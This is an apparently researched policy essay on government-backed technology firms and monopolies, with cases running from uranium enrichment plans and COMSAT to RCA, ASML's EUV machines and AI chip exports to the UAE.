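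The Geological Survey made the whole Landsat archive free in 2008. Free access and faster internet connections helped distribution grow from tens of thousands of images a year to more than a million. The Congressional Research Service's *Landsat* later listed the free-data policy among the things Congress would have to weigh if it considered commercialisation again. Arrow had described how people use information less than they should when its owner succeeds in charging for it. Making the images free solved that problem for Landsat, but taxpayers had to pay for the satellites.

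### Uranium Enrichment Associates

President Gerald Ford had proposed a more generous inducement in 1975. The government then owned all three American uranium enrichment plants, and private contractors ran them for a fee. Officials expected to need more capacity by about 1983. Ford's bill, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance Act, would have let the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which oversaw the plants, give private builders government technology and financial guarantees.

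The bill did not limit the number of builders, and the government had given 16 organisations permits to see classified enrichment information. But only one group, Uranium Enrichment Associates (UEA), offered to build the next plant with gaseous diffusion, the proven method, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. UEA then consisted of the construction company Bechtel and the Goodyear Tire and Rubber Company. It planned a plant costing about $3.5 billion near Dothan, Alabama, with 60 per cent of the money coming from abroad.

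In a letter to congressional auditors, the Energy Research and Development Administration said the proposal was meant to show that the United States was committed to supplying nuclear fuel at home and abroad, and to preserve the country's lead in the trade. The agency also hoped to create a competitive private industry and keep the construction costs out of the federal budget. The companies said they could not raise the money without help. The technology was secret and had no commercial record, the investment would take years to pay off, and many of the electricity companies that would buy the fuel were financially weak. Investors mainly feared that the project would fail, and an exclusive right would have done little to reassure them.

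UEA asked for protection against nearly every way of losing money:

- ERDA would supply essential parts and guarantee that the process worked.
- ERDA would buy surplus output in the first five years, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion.
- UEA could make the government buy out its American owners and take over their debts if the technology failed, licences came too late or customers' poor credit kept it from raising money. This option would last until a year after the plant reached full operation.
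- Customers would sign 25-year contracts that obliged them to pay whether or not they took the product, at prices that gave the owners a 15 per cent return after tax.

The bill capped the government's liability for all such projects at $8 billion. UEA's American owners would put in about $210 million of their own money. They would lose all of it only if the government showed that there had been gross mismanagement, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

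The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, recommended rejecting the offer. Its *Evaluation Of The Administration's Proposal For Government Assistance To Private Uranium Enrichment* called the project "essentially riskless" for UEA through construction and the first year of operation. GAO doubted that the government could ever prove gross mismanagement, since its own staff would help design the plant and train the workers.

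Arrow had warned that insurance against business failure weakens the incentive to succeed, and GAO found much the same problem with UEA, which would pass all its costs on to customers and so had no reason to reduce them. The customers could not switch to a cheaper supplier for 25 years, even if centrifuges made diffusion obsolete.

A public alternative also looked cheaper. ERDA could add the same capacity to its plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, for an estimated $2.1 billion, against $2.7 billion to build UEA's new plant. It could build half the addition first and the rest only if needed. But the Ohio plan also had a problem, because the local power company wanted the government to guarantee the securities of a new subsidiary that would supply the electricity.

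ERDA disagreed with GAO. It expected sales of enriched uranium to recoup anything it spent, and thought one successful private plant would encourage others. GAO replied that the plant would probably be the country's last diffusion plant, and that a plant without risk or competition would do little to create a real market.

The auditors were willing to support companies that wanted to build centrifuge plants, as long as they took on more of the risk. One of these companies, CENTAR, a joint venture of Electro-Nucleonics and Atlantic Richfield, offered to put up a quarter of the money and lose it if the project failed, unless government action caused the failure. CENTAR's plant would have needed much less capital than UEA's, so the offers are not strictly comparable, but private firms were clearly willing to invest on terms other than UEA's. The government had also held back private centrifuge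 development. Electro-Nucleonics and a partner had run a small centrifuge plant from 1965 to 1967, when the Atomic Energy Commission decided that privately funded centrifuge work was not in the national interest.

Congress never enacted the *Nuclear Fuel Assurance Act of 1975*, even after amendments that would have let it review and reject each deal. Besides the cost of the guarantees, the plan had weak commercial support. UEA had no firm commitments from the foreign investors it was counting on, and its letters of interest from American utilities covered only about 60 per cent of the domestic customers it needed.

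The demand forecasts also turned out to be shaky. In its 1980 *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy*, GAO was not convinced that foreign demand required the new enrichment plant that Congress had authorised in 1975. By 1988 the government's enrichment business, which Congress later privatised, had billions of dollars in unrecovered costs and had paid billions for electricity it did not use, according to GAO's *The Future of DOE's Uranium Enrichment Program*. Public ownership had not protected the government from bad forecasts, but ERDA could have stopped after building half of its addition, whereas UEA's plan would have committed its customers to a full-size plant for 25 years.

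## One company for one shared system

Even when investors need no encouragement, a government may choose a single company because it expects a technology to work best as a single system. Congress accepted this argument when it chartered the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) in 1962. Supporters argued that a second satellite system would waste money, and also that all the parts of a worldwide network had to work together.

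### Natural monopoly and technical unity

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Suppose customers want an amount Q, and C(Q) is the cost of producing it. One firm has the advantage if, however two firms might split the output into q₁ and q₂:

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

In an invented example, a satellite costs 100 to build and launch, costs almost nothing to run and can carry 1,000 telephone calls at once. If customers need room for 900 calls, one firm can serve them with one satellite. Two firms would need a satellite each, so the cost would double and more than half the capacity would go unused. But if customers need room for 10,000 calls, they need ten satellites, which cost 1,000 whether one firm owns them all or two firms own five each. A natural monopoly can therefore disappear as the market grows.

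Forecasts in the early 1960s suggested that demand would be too small for a second satellite system. The economist Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, collected estimates that one satellite over the Atlantic could carry more than 1,000 voice channels. Forecasters expected transatlantic traffic to need about 900 channels by 1970, and undersea cables would already supply about 600 of them. Levin thought this spare capacity was perhaps the most serious obstacle to a second system. Raising the money was less of a problem, since a global system would cost an estimated $400 million to $500 million, and AT&T and the British Post Office expected to spend $363 million on new cables in three years.

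Ground stations in a shared satellite system need compatible equipment, but they don't need a common owner, just as an international phone call doesn't need the same telephone company at both ends. A station in Brazil can reach one in Italy only if both work with the same satellite, on frequencies that nobody else is using. The 1962 act told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and radio companies, to make sure that all the stations and satellites worked together. It also let both COMSAT and the telephone companies own ground stations.

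Neither claim is enough to justify private ownership of COMSAT. If one system is cheapest, a government agency could run it just as well as a private company. Levin compared satellites to roads and airways, which the government provided and private trucking companies and airlines used. A government satellite would also have avoided the conflict of interest that arises when a telephone company controls a link that its rivals need.

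### What the Kennedy administration wanted

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system and carried virtually all overseas calls, forced the government to decide. In 1960 it asked the FCC for permission to launch an experimental satellite, which it hoped to follow quickly with a working system. Whalen recounts in *Communications Satellites* that officials were surprised and had no policy ready.

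The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man into space in April 1961. President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a worldwide communications satellite system, and Kennedy announced both plans in May.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) identifies three aims behind the satellite plan that led to Intelsat. The administration wanted a quick victory in a field where the country was ahead. It wanted to reach developing countries first, to spread American influence and keep them from becoming communist. And it wanted to stop AT&T from owning the system, because officials expected the company to serve only rich countries. The State Department also didn't want a telephone company negotiating with foreign governments on its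 own.

The departments disagreed about ownership. The Department of Defense favoured a private owner because it thought public ownership would need a new law, which would cause delay. The State Department preferred a public owner, partly to keep control of the negotiations and partly because it expected other countries to view one more favourably. The Justice Department also wanted public ownership because it feared a monopoly. Edward Welsh, who drafted the president's policy statement, told the COMSAT History Project that he brought together officials from ten agencies, and that their last meeting, on 5 July 1961, lasted five hours.

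In a statement later that month, Kennedy called for private ownership with conditions, including worldwide coverage, foreign participation, equal access and competitive bidding for equipment. The compromise gave Defense the private owner it wanted, but it didn't save the time Defense had hoped, because Kennedy's plan also needed a law and Congress took another 13 months to pass one.

### The choices in Congress

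Congress considered several ways to own a single system, and Levin reviewed the case for each:

| Owner | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T alone | Money and experience | Control of both satellites and the competing cables |
| A group of telephone and telegraph companies | Easier to manage than a larger group | Likely to favour its members and their equipment makers |
| Newcomers with no stake in communications or equipment | Fewer conflicts of interest | Slow to raise money and gain expertise |
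| The government | Equal access and control over rates | Break with the tradition of private telephone companies |
| A company owned by carriers and the public | Wider ownership, with the carriers' expertise | Rivals cooperating inside one company |

Nobody formally proposed giving the system to AT&T alone. A bill introduced in January 1962 would have limited ownership to the communications carriers, companies such as AT&T that sold telephone and telegraph services to the public. The FCC had already endorsed that approach, and critics complained that it had taken advice from the companies it was supposed to regulate. Kennedy's bill followed in February and opened half the shares to the public. Later that month, supporters of government ownership, led by Senators Estes Kefauver and Wayne Morse, introduced a third bill.

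In the letter accompanying his bill, Kennedy told Congress that satellite communication was "essentially private enterprise in character". Other supporters expected a private company to attract engineers faster and operate more efficiently, and some feared that a public satellite system would lead the government into the rest of the telephone business. Levin found that crucial factual assumptions behind the rejection of public ownership were still in dispute when Congress voted. One was that only a private company could move quickly, even though the government had the rockets and much of the expertise.

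Bernard Fensterwald, the staff director of Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee, later explained the opponents' position in *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (Seavey, 1985). He argued that taxpayers had paid for the research, which he put at $2 billion, so the government should keep the system. If it insisted on private ownership, it should share the research with several competing companies. He saw nothing about satellites that required a monopoly, only a need to regulate heights and frequencies. This is a good answer to the claim about technical unity, but it doesn't address the forecast that one satellite would have spare capacity.

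Morse and a small group of liberal Democrats tried to block the bill in the Senate with a filibuster. Time's *The Congress* reported that they called it a "giveaway", mainly to AT&T. On 14 August 1962 the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate, three votes more than the required two-thirds, according to the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions*. It was the first successful vote to end a Senate debate since 1927.

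Fensterwald believed the opponents had nearly won, and the vote to end debate was close, but their alternatives had little support. The day after that vote, the Senate set aside Morse's proposal for a government satellite authority by 73 to 13, according to Voteview's record of Senate vote 327. Voteview also records that the Senate had already rejected, by 56 to 19, Senator Albert Gore's amendment to put the State Department in charge of foreign agreements. The House accepted the Senate's version by 372 to 10, and Kennedy signed it on 31 August.

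### The terms of the 1962 act

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorised a profit-making company that would not be a government agency. It did not forbid rival systems, and expressly allowed others if the government had unique needs or the national interest required them. But it authorised only one company, and directed NASA to launch that company's satellites and help with its research in return for payment. Kennedy called such a system "by nature a Government-created monopoly", as quoted in Shifflet's *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (1985).

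The act set these terms:

- The company had fifteen directors. The president appointed three with the Senate's consent, the carriers that owned shares elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. No carrier could vote for more than three.
- The carriers together could own no more than 50 per cent of the voting shares. No other shareholder could own more than 10 per cent.
- The FCC had to give all authorised carriers access to the system without discrimination and at reasonable charges.
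- The FCC had to ensure effective competition when COMSAT and the carriers bought equipment, and to see that small businesses had a fair chance to sell to them.
- The FCC had to regulate rates so that the public benefited from any savings that satellites made possible.
- The president supervised COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments, and the company had to inform the State Department whenever it began business negotiations abroad.
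- The Attorney General could take the company to court if it acted against the purposes of the act. Congress reserved the right to amend or repeal the law at any time.

Because no competitor was expected, Congress tried to get some of the benefits of competition by putting people with opposing interests on the same board. The rules on shares and votes limited AT&T, which bought 29 per cent of the stock but could help elect only three directors.

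They did less about AT&T's power as a customer. If AT&T sent its calls through its own cables instead of by satellite, COMSAT would have to spread its costs over less traffic and charge everyone else more. Levin doubted that anything short of a second satellite system could prevent this kind of domination.

The purchasing rules also had a weakness, because several carriers owned equipment manufacturers. If COMSAT paid those manufacturers too much, the carriers could pass the cost on to callers and keep the profit. The FCC was supposed to prevent this, but it had little experience of supervising private companies' purchases. The lawyer Bennett Boskey warned at a 1963 meeting that an overzealous commission might cause intolerable delays (NASA, *Conference on the Law of Space and of Satellite Communications*, 1964). COMSAT's own rules gave some protection by barring directors from voting on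 contracts with firms in which they had a substantial financial interest.

The company's choice of its first satellites was an early test. AT&T favoured medium orbits, in which satellites move across the sky and ground stations must track them. Levin described designs with 15 to 40 such satellites and ground stations costing about $9.4 million each. A satellite in the much higher geosynchronous orbit circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stand still. Three could cover nearly all the inhabited world, with ground stations costing about $1.3 million each.

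COMSAT turned down a joint offer from AT&T and RCA, another shareholder, and bought a geosynchronous satellite from Hughes Aircraft. Critics had feared that the company would stick to the older approach to protect its owners' investments. Fensterwald still thought AT&T dominated COMSAT, although AT&T did not get its way on this important decision.

### Intelsat and the first satellites

COMSAT could not build a worldwide system by itself, because other countries controlled their own telephone networks and would have to allow ground stations on their territory. It first planned to own the satellites and lease channels to each country separately. European governments disliked how much power this would give the Americans, so they negotiated as a group. In August 1964, 19 countries including the United States signed agreements to create Intelsat, an international organisation that would own the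 satellites, with COMSAT managing the system.

Votes were allocated by expected use of the system, so the United States began with about 60 per cent. The agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. In return for accepting American control, the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate after five years.

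COMSAT had sold its shares earlier in 1964 and raised $200 million. Investors applied for more shares than it had to sell, and by August the company had 130,000 stockholders, according to Johnson's *Remarks to Members of the Communications Satellite Corporation Board* (1964). Levin noted a concern that small investors might take the three directors appointed by the President as a sign that the government vouched for the company.

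The first commercial satellite, Early Bird, went up on 6 April 1965. A third generation of satellites completed worldwide coverage in July 1969, days before the first moon landing. This was at least two years late, since Johnson (1964) had expected to launch a global system in 1966 and 1967. Even so, it was about seven years after the act and five after Intelsat was created.

Over the following decades, according to Whalen, the cost of a circuit to carriers fell from almost $100,000 to a few thousand dollars, and the price of a call fell from more than $10 a minute to less than $1. Better satellites and, later, competition contributed to these declines, so the figures can't show how well COMSAT's rates were regulated.

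### Why it happened so quickly

The dates suggest that COMSAT's privileged position had little to do with the speed of the first launch. AT&T built Telstar itself and paid NASA to launch it. The satellite was already working on 11 July 1962, when Kennedy (1962) praised it in *Statement by the President on the Telstar Communications Satellite* as an example of cooperation between government and business. He signed the act seven weeks later.

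NASA had also paid RCA to build a medium-orbit satellite, Relay, and had given Hughes a sole-source contract for a geosynchronous one, Syncom. By 1964 two satellites of each of the three types had worked in space. On 19 August that year NASA launched Syncom 3, the first satellite in geostationary orbit (a geosynchronous orbit above the equator), which carried live television of the Tokyo Olympics to the United States (Quest, 2025). So when COMSAT bought Early Bird from Hughes, the firm had already built the same kind of satellite at public expense.

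The rockets also came from the government. The Delta, which launched all the early communications satellites, combined a military missile with an upper stage from an earlier space programme. Many of the ground stations were ready too. AT&T and NASA had arranged for foreign partners to take part in their experiments, and by the time of Early Bird, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan had stations.

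All three experimental satellites also relied on private research, using a type of amplifier tube that AT&T's Bell Laboratories had perfected. The Department of Defense cancelled its own geosynchronous satellite, Advent, in 1962 before it ever flew, because of its complexity, rising costs and delays to its rocket. Public money worked best when several teams were trying different designs, and COMSAT benefited because it could choose among them.

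COMSAT probably mattered most for coverage. In 1962 it was widely agreed that business demand alone would not pay for a global system within a decade. COMSAT had $200 million, a duty to serve poorer countries and help from the State Department, so it could start before there was enough traffic to pay for the system. AT&T had asked for permission in 1960, so left to itself it might have opened a transatlantic service sooner, but it had less reason to serve countries with few telephones.

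None of this required COMSAT to be the only company. The government could have paid any company to serve unprofitable countries, or built the system itself. The best argument for a monopoly was the cost of duplicating a half-empty network, and that applied mainly to the early years.

### How the privileges ended

Intelsat's foreign members were unhappy that they received so little of the work. According to Shifflet, foreign companies received none of the contract work for the first generation of satellites, 2.3 per cent for the second and 4.6 per cent for the third. Intelsat had to choose the best equipment at the best price, which usually meant American equipment. A European industry group complained that Europe had put in 28 per cent of the capital but received less than 4 per cent of the spending.

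The promised renegotiation began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from COMSAT in a transition that lasted until 1979. They also set out a procedure for countries that wanted separate systems.

COMSAT looked for other business, including domestic satellites with AT&T and a service for ships. The FCC worried that this would distract COMSAT from its duties to Intelsat, and in 1980 proposed splitting it into two companies. Shifflet blames the law, in which Congress left COMSAT free to seek profits elsewhere but did not plan for the time when the company would no longer control the international system.

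Competition grew along with demand. Western Union launched the first American domestic satellite in 1974, regional systems followed, and by 1986 Intelsat had a private rival, Pan American Satellite. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988 and ended satellites' large price advantage. By the early 1990s, six companies were running 36 satellites that served the United States, and Intelsat's capacity had grown from a few hundred telephone circuits to hundreds of thousands. As in the example of the ten satellites, the market was large enough for several owners.

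Competition also put pressure on Intelsat's commitment to poorer countries. Rivals could concentrate on busy, profitable routes, where Intelsat had to cut its prices to keep customers. Its rules against price discrimination then forced it to cut prices on quiet routes too. Forethought gives this as one reason rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat. Another was the end of the Cold War, after which the United States had less need to win over developing countries.

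Congress withdrew COMSAT's remaining privileges in 2000 through the ORBIT Act, now part of the amended *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*. Customers could then buy capacity directly from Intelsat, and federal agencies had no duty to prefer its satellites. The law also ended the special rules on COMSAT's directors and shares and barred any satellite operator from holding exclusive rights to traffic between the United States and another country. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

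COMSAT lost its role managing Intelsat much sooner than it lost its privileges in the United States. The Europeans had insisted on a date for renegotiation, so the Americans had to defend the arrangement after five years. Congress could have repealed the 1962 act at any time, but the act had no expiry date, and most of COMSAT's special position lasted 38 years.

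## Keeping technology in national hands

Congress let the president supervise COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments because it expected the company to advance American foreign policy as well as carry telephone calls. Governments have also wanted national control over technology that needs no shared network. They argue that unless a trusted domestic firm holds the technology, a foreign firm or state will control it. A foreign owner might refuse to supply it during a war, for example, or pass its secrets to another government.

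Keeping technology in national hands is a reason to exclude foreign firms, but not to choose only one domestic firm. A country could let ten of its own companies make radio transmitters and still keep foreign ones out. To justify licensing only one firm, a government needs another reason, perhaps that its companies are too weak to compete with a foreign rival unless they combine, or that none of them owns enough patents to build a working product.

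### Ownership, manufacture and exports

People who want a technology in "national hands" may mean that nationals should own the company, that the factories should be in the country, or that the government should decide who abroad can buy the product. A government can have any one of these without the others.

| What the government secures | What it gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic ownership | Owners and directors who answer to its laws | The firm moves production abroad or sells to a hostile country |
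| Domestic manufacture | Factories and skilled workers within reach in a crisis | A foreign parent closes the plant or takes the know-how home |
| Control of exports | A veto over foreign buyers | Buyers find another supplier, or develop their own |

An Australian company owns most of the firm licensed to use SILEX, a laser enrichment process, but the planned plant is in Kentucky and the US government controls the secret parts of the technology. A government should care most about where the factory is if it fears losing its supply in a war, and about exports if it fears that an enemy will buy the product. Requiring domestic ownership is an indirect way to address either risk.

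### The Navy's appeal to General Electric

In 1919 the US Navy used the national-control argument to stop General Electric (GE) from selling a radio transmitter, the Alexanderson alternator, to the British Marconi company. The alternator produced a steady radio wave strong enough to cross an ocean, and Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) recounts that Marconi wanted exclusive use of the alternator and offered about $3 million for 24 transmitters. When GE insisted on royalties, Marconi offered another $1 million towards development costs.

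Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted the government to own the country's radio stations but could not persuade Congress. Commander Stanford Hooper, a naval radio officer, warned Daniels about GE's planned sale, and Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary, asked GE to consult the Navy before signing anything.

On 7 and 8 April, Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard, the director of naval communications, met GE's leaders in New York. Bullard argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications. He also told Owen Young, who was handling the matter for GE, that President Woodrow Wilson was concerned. Nobody looked into Wilson's role until 1929, after both he and Bullard had died, so it is hard to know how far Bullard was following orders.

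Hooper wrote in an account of the meeting for Radio Broadcast magazine that Young came to see the sale as "unpatriotic". GE's directors pointed out that they had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and that no American company could buy it. They gave up the sale anyway, which left GE without a customer.

The Navy and GE decided to create an American company to run an international radio service using the alternator. Young thought the company would fail without a government charter and a monopoly. By the end of May the Navy and GE had a draft in which the Navy promised to urge Congress to give the company sole rights to long-distance radio. Daniels liked much of the plan and had the authority to sign it. But he thought it created a monopoly and wanted to consult the Cabinet and Congress first, and GE went ahead without him.

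The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), incorporated in October 1919, therefore had neither a statutory charter nor an exclusive licence from the government. It built its position by buying companies and collecting patents. GE first bought out the British shareholders of American Marconi, which owned high-powered stations and had a contract to maintain the radio equipment on 400 government ships. They sold partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign-controlled stations. Daniels also helped GE by promising not to let a rival, the Federal Telegraph Company, build commercial transmitters until he had decided on the charter.

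RCA wrote the Navy's concerns into its articles of incorporation. Only US citizens could be directors or officers. Foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 per cent of the stock, and their certificates had to identify them as foreign shares. The government could take part in running the company as far as the directors thought advisable. RCA invited Wilson to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings, though the directors did not have to follow them. Bullard attended 29 of the 32 meetings held while he had the job.

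### The patent pool and the antitrust suit

RCA could not yet offer a complete radio system, because several companies held patents that the others needed. Between 1919 and 1921, RCA, GE, AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company signed agreements to share their radio patents. AT&T and Westinghouse also became part-owners of RCA. GE would make 60 per cent of the equipment that RCA sold and Westinghouse 40 per cent.

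The Navy had encouraged GE and AT&T to share patents. Without an agreement, nobody could legally make the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified radio signals, for general sale. Naval officials expected RCA to license reputable manufacturers freely, but RCA refused to sell tubes to competing radio services, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. In December 1920 Hooper complained to Young that several people at RCA were determined to monopolise radio equipment. A month later he added that the company's staff were starting to tell the Navy what equipment it could have.

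By the end of 1921 the Navy was trying to restore some of the competition it had helped to remove. Hooper still thought a monopoly necessary that summer, but in December he told Senator Elihu Root that monopoly was "a very bad thing". The Navy supported Federal Telegraph's plan to build radio stations in China, which would have given RCA an American rival across the Pacific. Young replied that competition between American stations would help foreigners at the country's expense. But Federal was short of money, and in 1922 it formed a joint company with RCA, which took a 70 per cent stake.

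RCA also worked closely with the foreign companies that its founders had wanted to keep out. It arranged to exchange messages with British Marconi before the end of 1919. Two years later, with the Navy's approval, it joined British, French and German companies as an equal partner in a South American consortium, though the Americans got the chairmanship, which carried a veto. But when Young proposed a similar consortium for China, the new navy secretary, Edwin Denby, warned that an international pool would submerge each country's interests in those of the group.

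Denby also pointed to a simpler solution, a ban on licensing foreigners to build radio stations in the United States. This would have kept Marconi out without giving RCA power over other American companies. It would not have ended the deadlock over patents, but the companies could have done that by licensing other manufacturers on fair terms. Howeth blames RCA for not doing so until 1927, and says its court battles cost shareholders and the public millions of dollars. He was a retired naval officer writing the Navy's official history and may have favoured the Navy's side, but the letters he quotes support the complaint.

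As broadcasting caught on, sales of radio sets jumped from 100,000 in 1922 to 550,000 in 1923. RCA could not meet the demand and sued other manufacturers for infringing its patents. According to EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure*, the Federal Trade Commission spent four years investigating the company before the Justice Department sued in 1930. Time's *Big Pool Punned* reported that the defendants settled to avoid a long and expensive trial, but insisted they had broken no law.

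In *United States v. Radio Corporation of America* (1932), the federal district court in Delaware ordered GE and Westinghouse to dispose of their RCA shares within three years and take their representatives off RCA's board. It also barred the companies from enforcing the exclusive parts of eight patent agreements. The court heard no evidence and did not decide whether anyone had violated the law.

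The settlement did not address RCA's limit on foreign shareholders. The government could break up the combination without giving up American ownership, which suggests that it had not needed the combination to keep ownership American. The Navy got the American company it had wanted in 1919 to run the country's long-distance radio, but competitors and customers paid for much more protection than that required.

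### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

GE had the best transmitter available. The US government faced a harder choice in the 1990s over a method of making computer chips, because the strongest companies in the field were foreign.

Chipmakers print circuits using lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, prints the finest circuits on today's chips. Scientists at the Department of Energy's laboratories developed the technique in the late 1980s as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme.

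When budget cuts threatened the research, Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices formed a consortium called EUV LLC to pay for it. In 1997 the consortium signed a cooperative research agreement with three of the laboratories. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported that the consortium would provide $250 million over three years, enough to cover the full cost, and that other US companies could join for at least $5 million.

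The consortium's members made chips, not lithography machines, so they needed a company to turn the research into a product. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report for Congress, puts the share of the world market for such machines held by Japan's Nikon at 50 per cent and Canon's at 29 per cent. The Dutch company ASML had 10 per cent, and all the American makers together had less than that. In January 1998 the consortium was negotiating with several suppliers, including Nikon.

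Critics feared that Nikon would take research begun with American taxpayers' money back to Japan and drive the remaining American machine makers out of business. Supporters replied that the consortium was paying for the work and should be free to choose the best supplier. They thought existing rules on manufacture and exports protected the country well enough that it didn't matter much who owned the supplier.

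The law was closer to the supporters' view. It allowed foreign companies to take part, but required the laboratories to prefer partners that would manufacture in the United States. For a foreign-controlled company, the laboratories also had to consider whether its government gave Americans similar opportunities. If a company could not promise to manufacture in the United States, the department could accept another benefit to the US economy, such as investment or research jobs.

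The US government kept Nikon and Canon out of the research, as critics had wanted, but in 1999 the Department of Energy allowed ASML to join. In return, ASML agreed to do research and manufacturing in the United States, and reportedly to buy more than half the parts for EUV machines it sold there from American suppliers. Silicon Valley Group, an American machine maker, also had access to the research, but ASML bought the company in 2001 with the US government's approval.

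If the aim was to preserve an American lithography industry, the decision failed. ASML, which assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes them, though start-ups are trying to compete, according to California Insider's *US Investing up to $150 Million in Chip Laser Startup xLight*. American chipmakers did get the machines they had wanted, and ASML (2026) says that Intel is using the newest type in high-volume production. According to CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a Dutch company commercialised a technology that American laboratories pioneered and Intel largely funded, and this holds lessons for policymakers.

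Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in a statement published by NIST that America had "ceded the frontier of advanced lithography to others". He was announcing support for xLight, an American start-up developing a new laser for lithography. But xLight wants to build a light source that could connect to machines made by ASML or others, so its success would not necessarily give the United States its own EUV manufacturer.

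### Whether export controls vindicate the choice of ASML

Defenders of the decision can point out that the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China, and since 2023 has also restricted exports of some older models. The United States also has some legal leverage, because its export rules can cover foreign equipment that contains American parts or technology, and ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

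The 1999 conditions probably explain only a little of this influence. ASML acquired the San Diego business in 2013 by buying the American company Cymer. The United States still had to persuade the Dutch government, which issues the export licences. While the two governments negotiated over the older machines, ASML kept selling them to Chinese companies.

This influence does not justify excluding Nikon and Canon either. Japan is also an American ally, and it introduced its own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023. If Nikon had joined, Washington would probably have had similar influence over its exports, and there might now be two suppliers. The success in keeping machines from China came years later and is separate from the dispute that Schacht and McLoughlin described, which was about American companies losing business to Japan.

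The episode is better evidence that a country can restrict a technology that foreigners own and manufacture, provided the foreign government cooperates. Schacht and McLoughlin thought it nearly impossible to keep technology within national borders. The controls on EUV machines have worked better than that view suggests, though it helps that there is only one manufacturer to watch.

### Microsoft's chips in the United Arab Emirates

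The United States has also used export licences to keep some control over advanced AI chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, and runs data centres in the UAE. Under President Joe Biden, it was one of the few companies to get licences to ship Nvidia's advanced chips there. Microsoft (2025) says these licences allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

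In September 2025 the Trump administration allowed Microsoft to send the equivalent of another 60,400 A100 chips. Fortune (2025) reported this as more than 60,000 chips, but the actual number would be far smaller because Microsoft planned to send GB300s, which are much more powerful than the older A100s.

The public knows only the outline of the conditions. GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE* reported that the Biden administration would bar China, its officials and people under sanctions from using Microsoft's facility. Microsoft called the safeguards in the 2025 licences "stringent" but did not list them. Microsoft and G42 also agreed, in consultation with both governments, to meet or exceed US standards on security, export controls and customer checks.

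In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced these licences with a list of approved recipients. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, moved the UAE into a group of close trading partners but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips. It exempted UAE government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Microsoft no longer needs a licence to bring chips into the UAE, as long as everyone who will use them is on the list.

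Some general restrictions still apply to the approved companies. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in China. They also need one if they know somebody will use the chips to train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department did not say whether the conditions in Microsoft's earlier licences still cover the chips already shipped. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advised exporters to check whether they could move existing licensed shipments to the easier rules.

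The department did not explain why it chose those eight American companies. Others can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, must decide within 30 days. Approval is at the government's discretion, as it was with the king's licence to import gunpowder under the 1685 act, so this is not a qualifying licence. It doesn't give anyone a monopoly either, because several companies are approved and the rest can still apply for ordinary export licences.

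G42 and Core42 received less secure terms. Their approval will expire on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or the department renews it. The department has not defined the term. Export control experts quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a condition and did not know whether G42 could simply incorporate in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake. Incorporation alone could leave the same people in charge, while a sale would change the ownership but leave the data centres in the Gulf.

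Their location matters because the UAE is close to a war, and American ownership does not protect facilities there from physical damage. Strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon facilities in the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones.

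Besides control of the chips, the government cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States as reasons for the new rule. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, had joined a deal to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company started by President Trump's family. Democrats called the investment a conflict of interest, and the White House denied that there was one. Whether or not there was one, officials can reward allies and business partners more easily when they name companies one by one than when they follow published standards.

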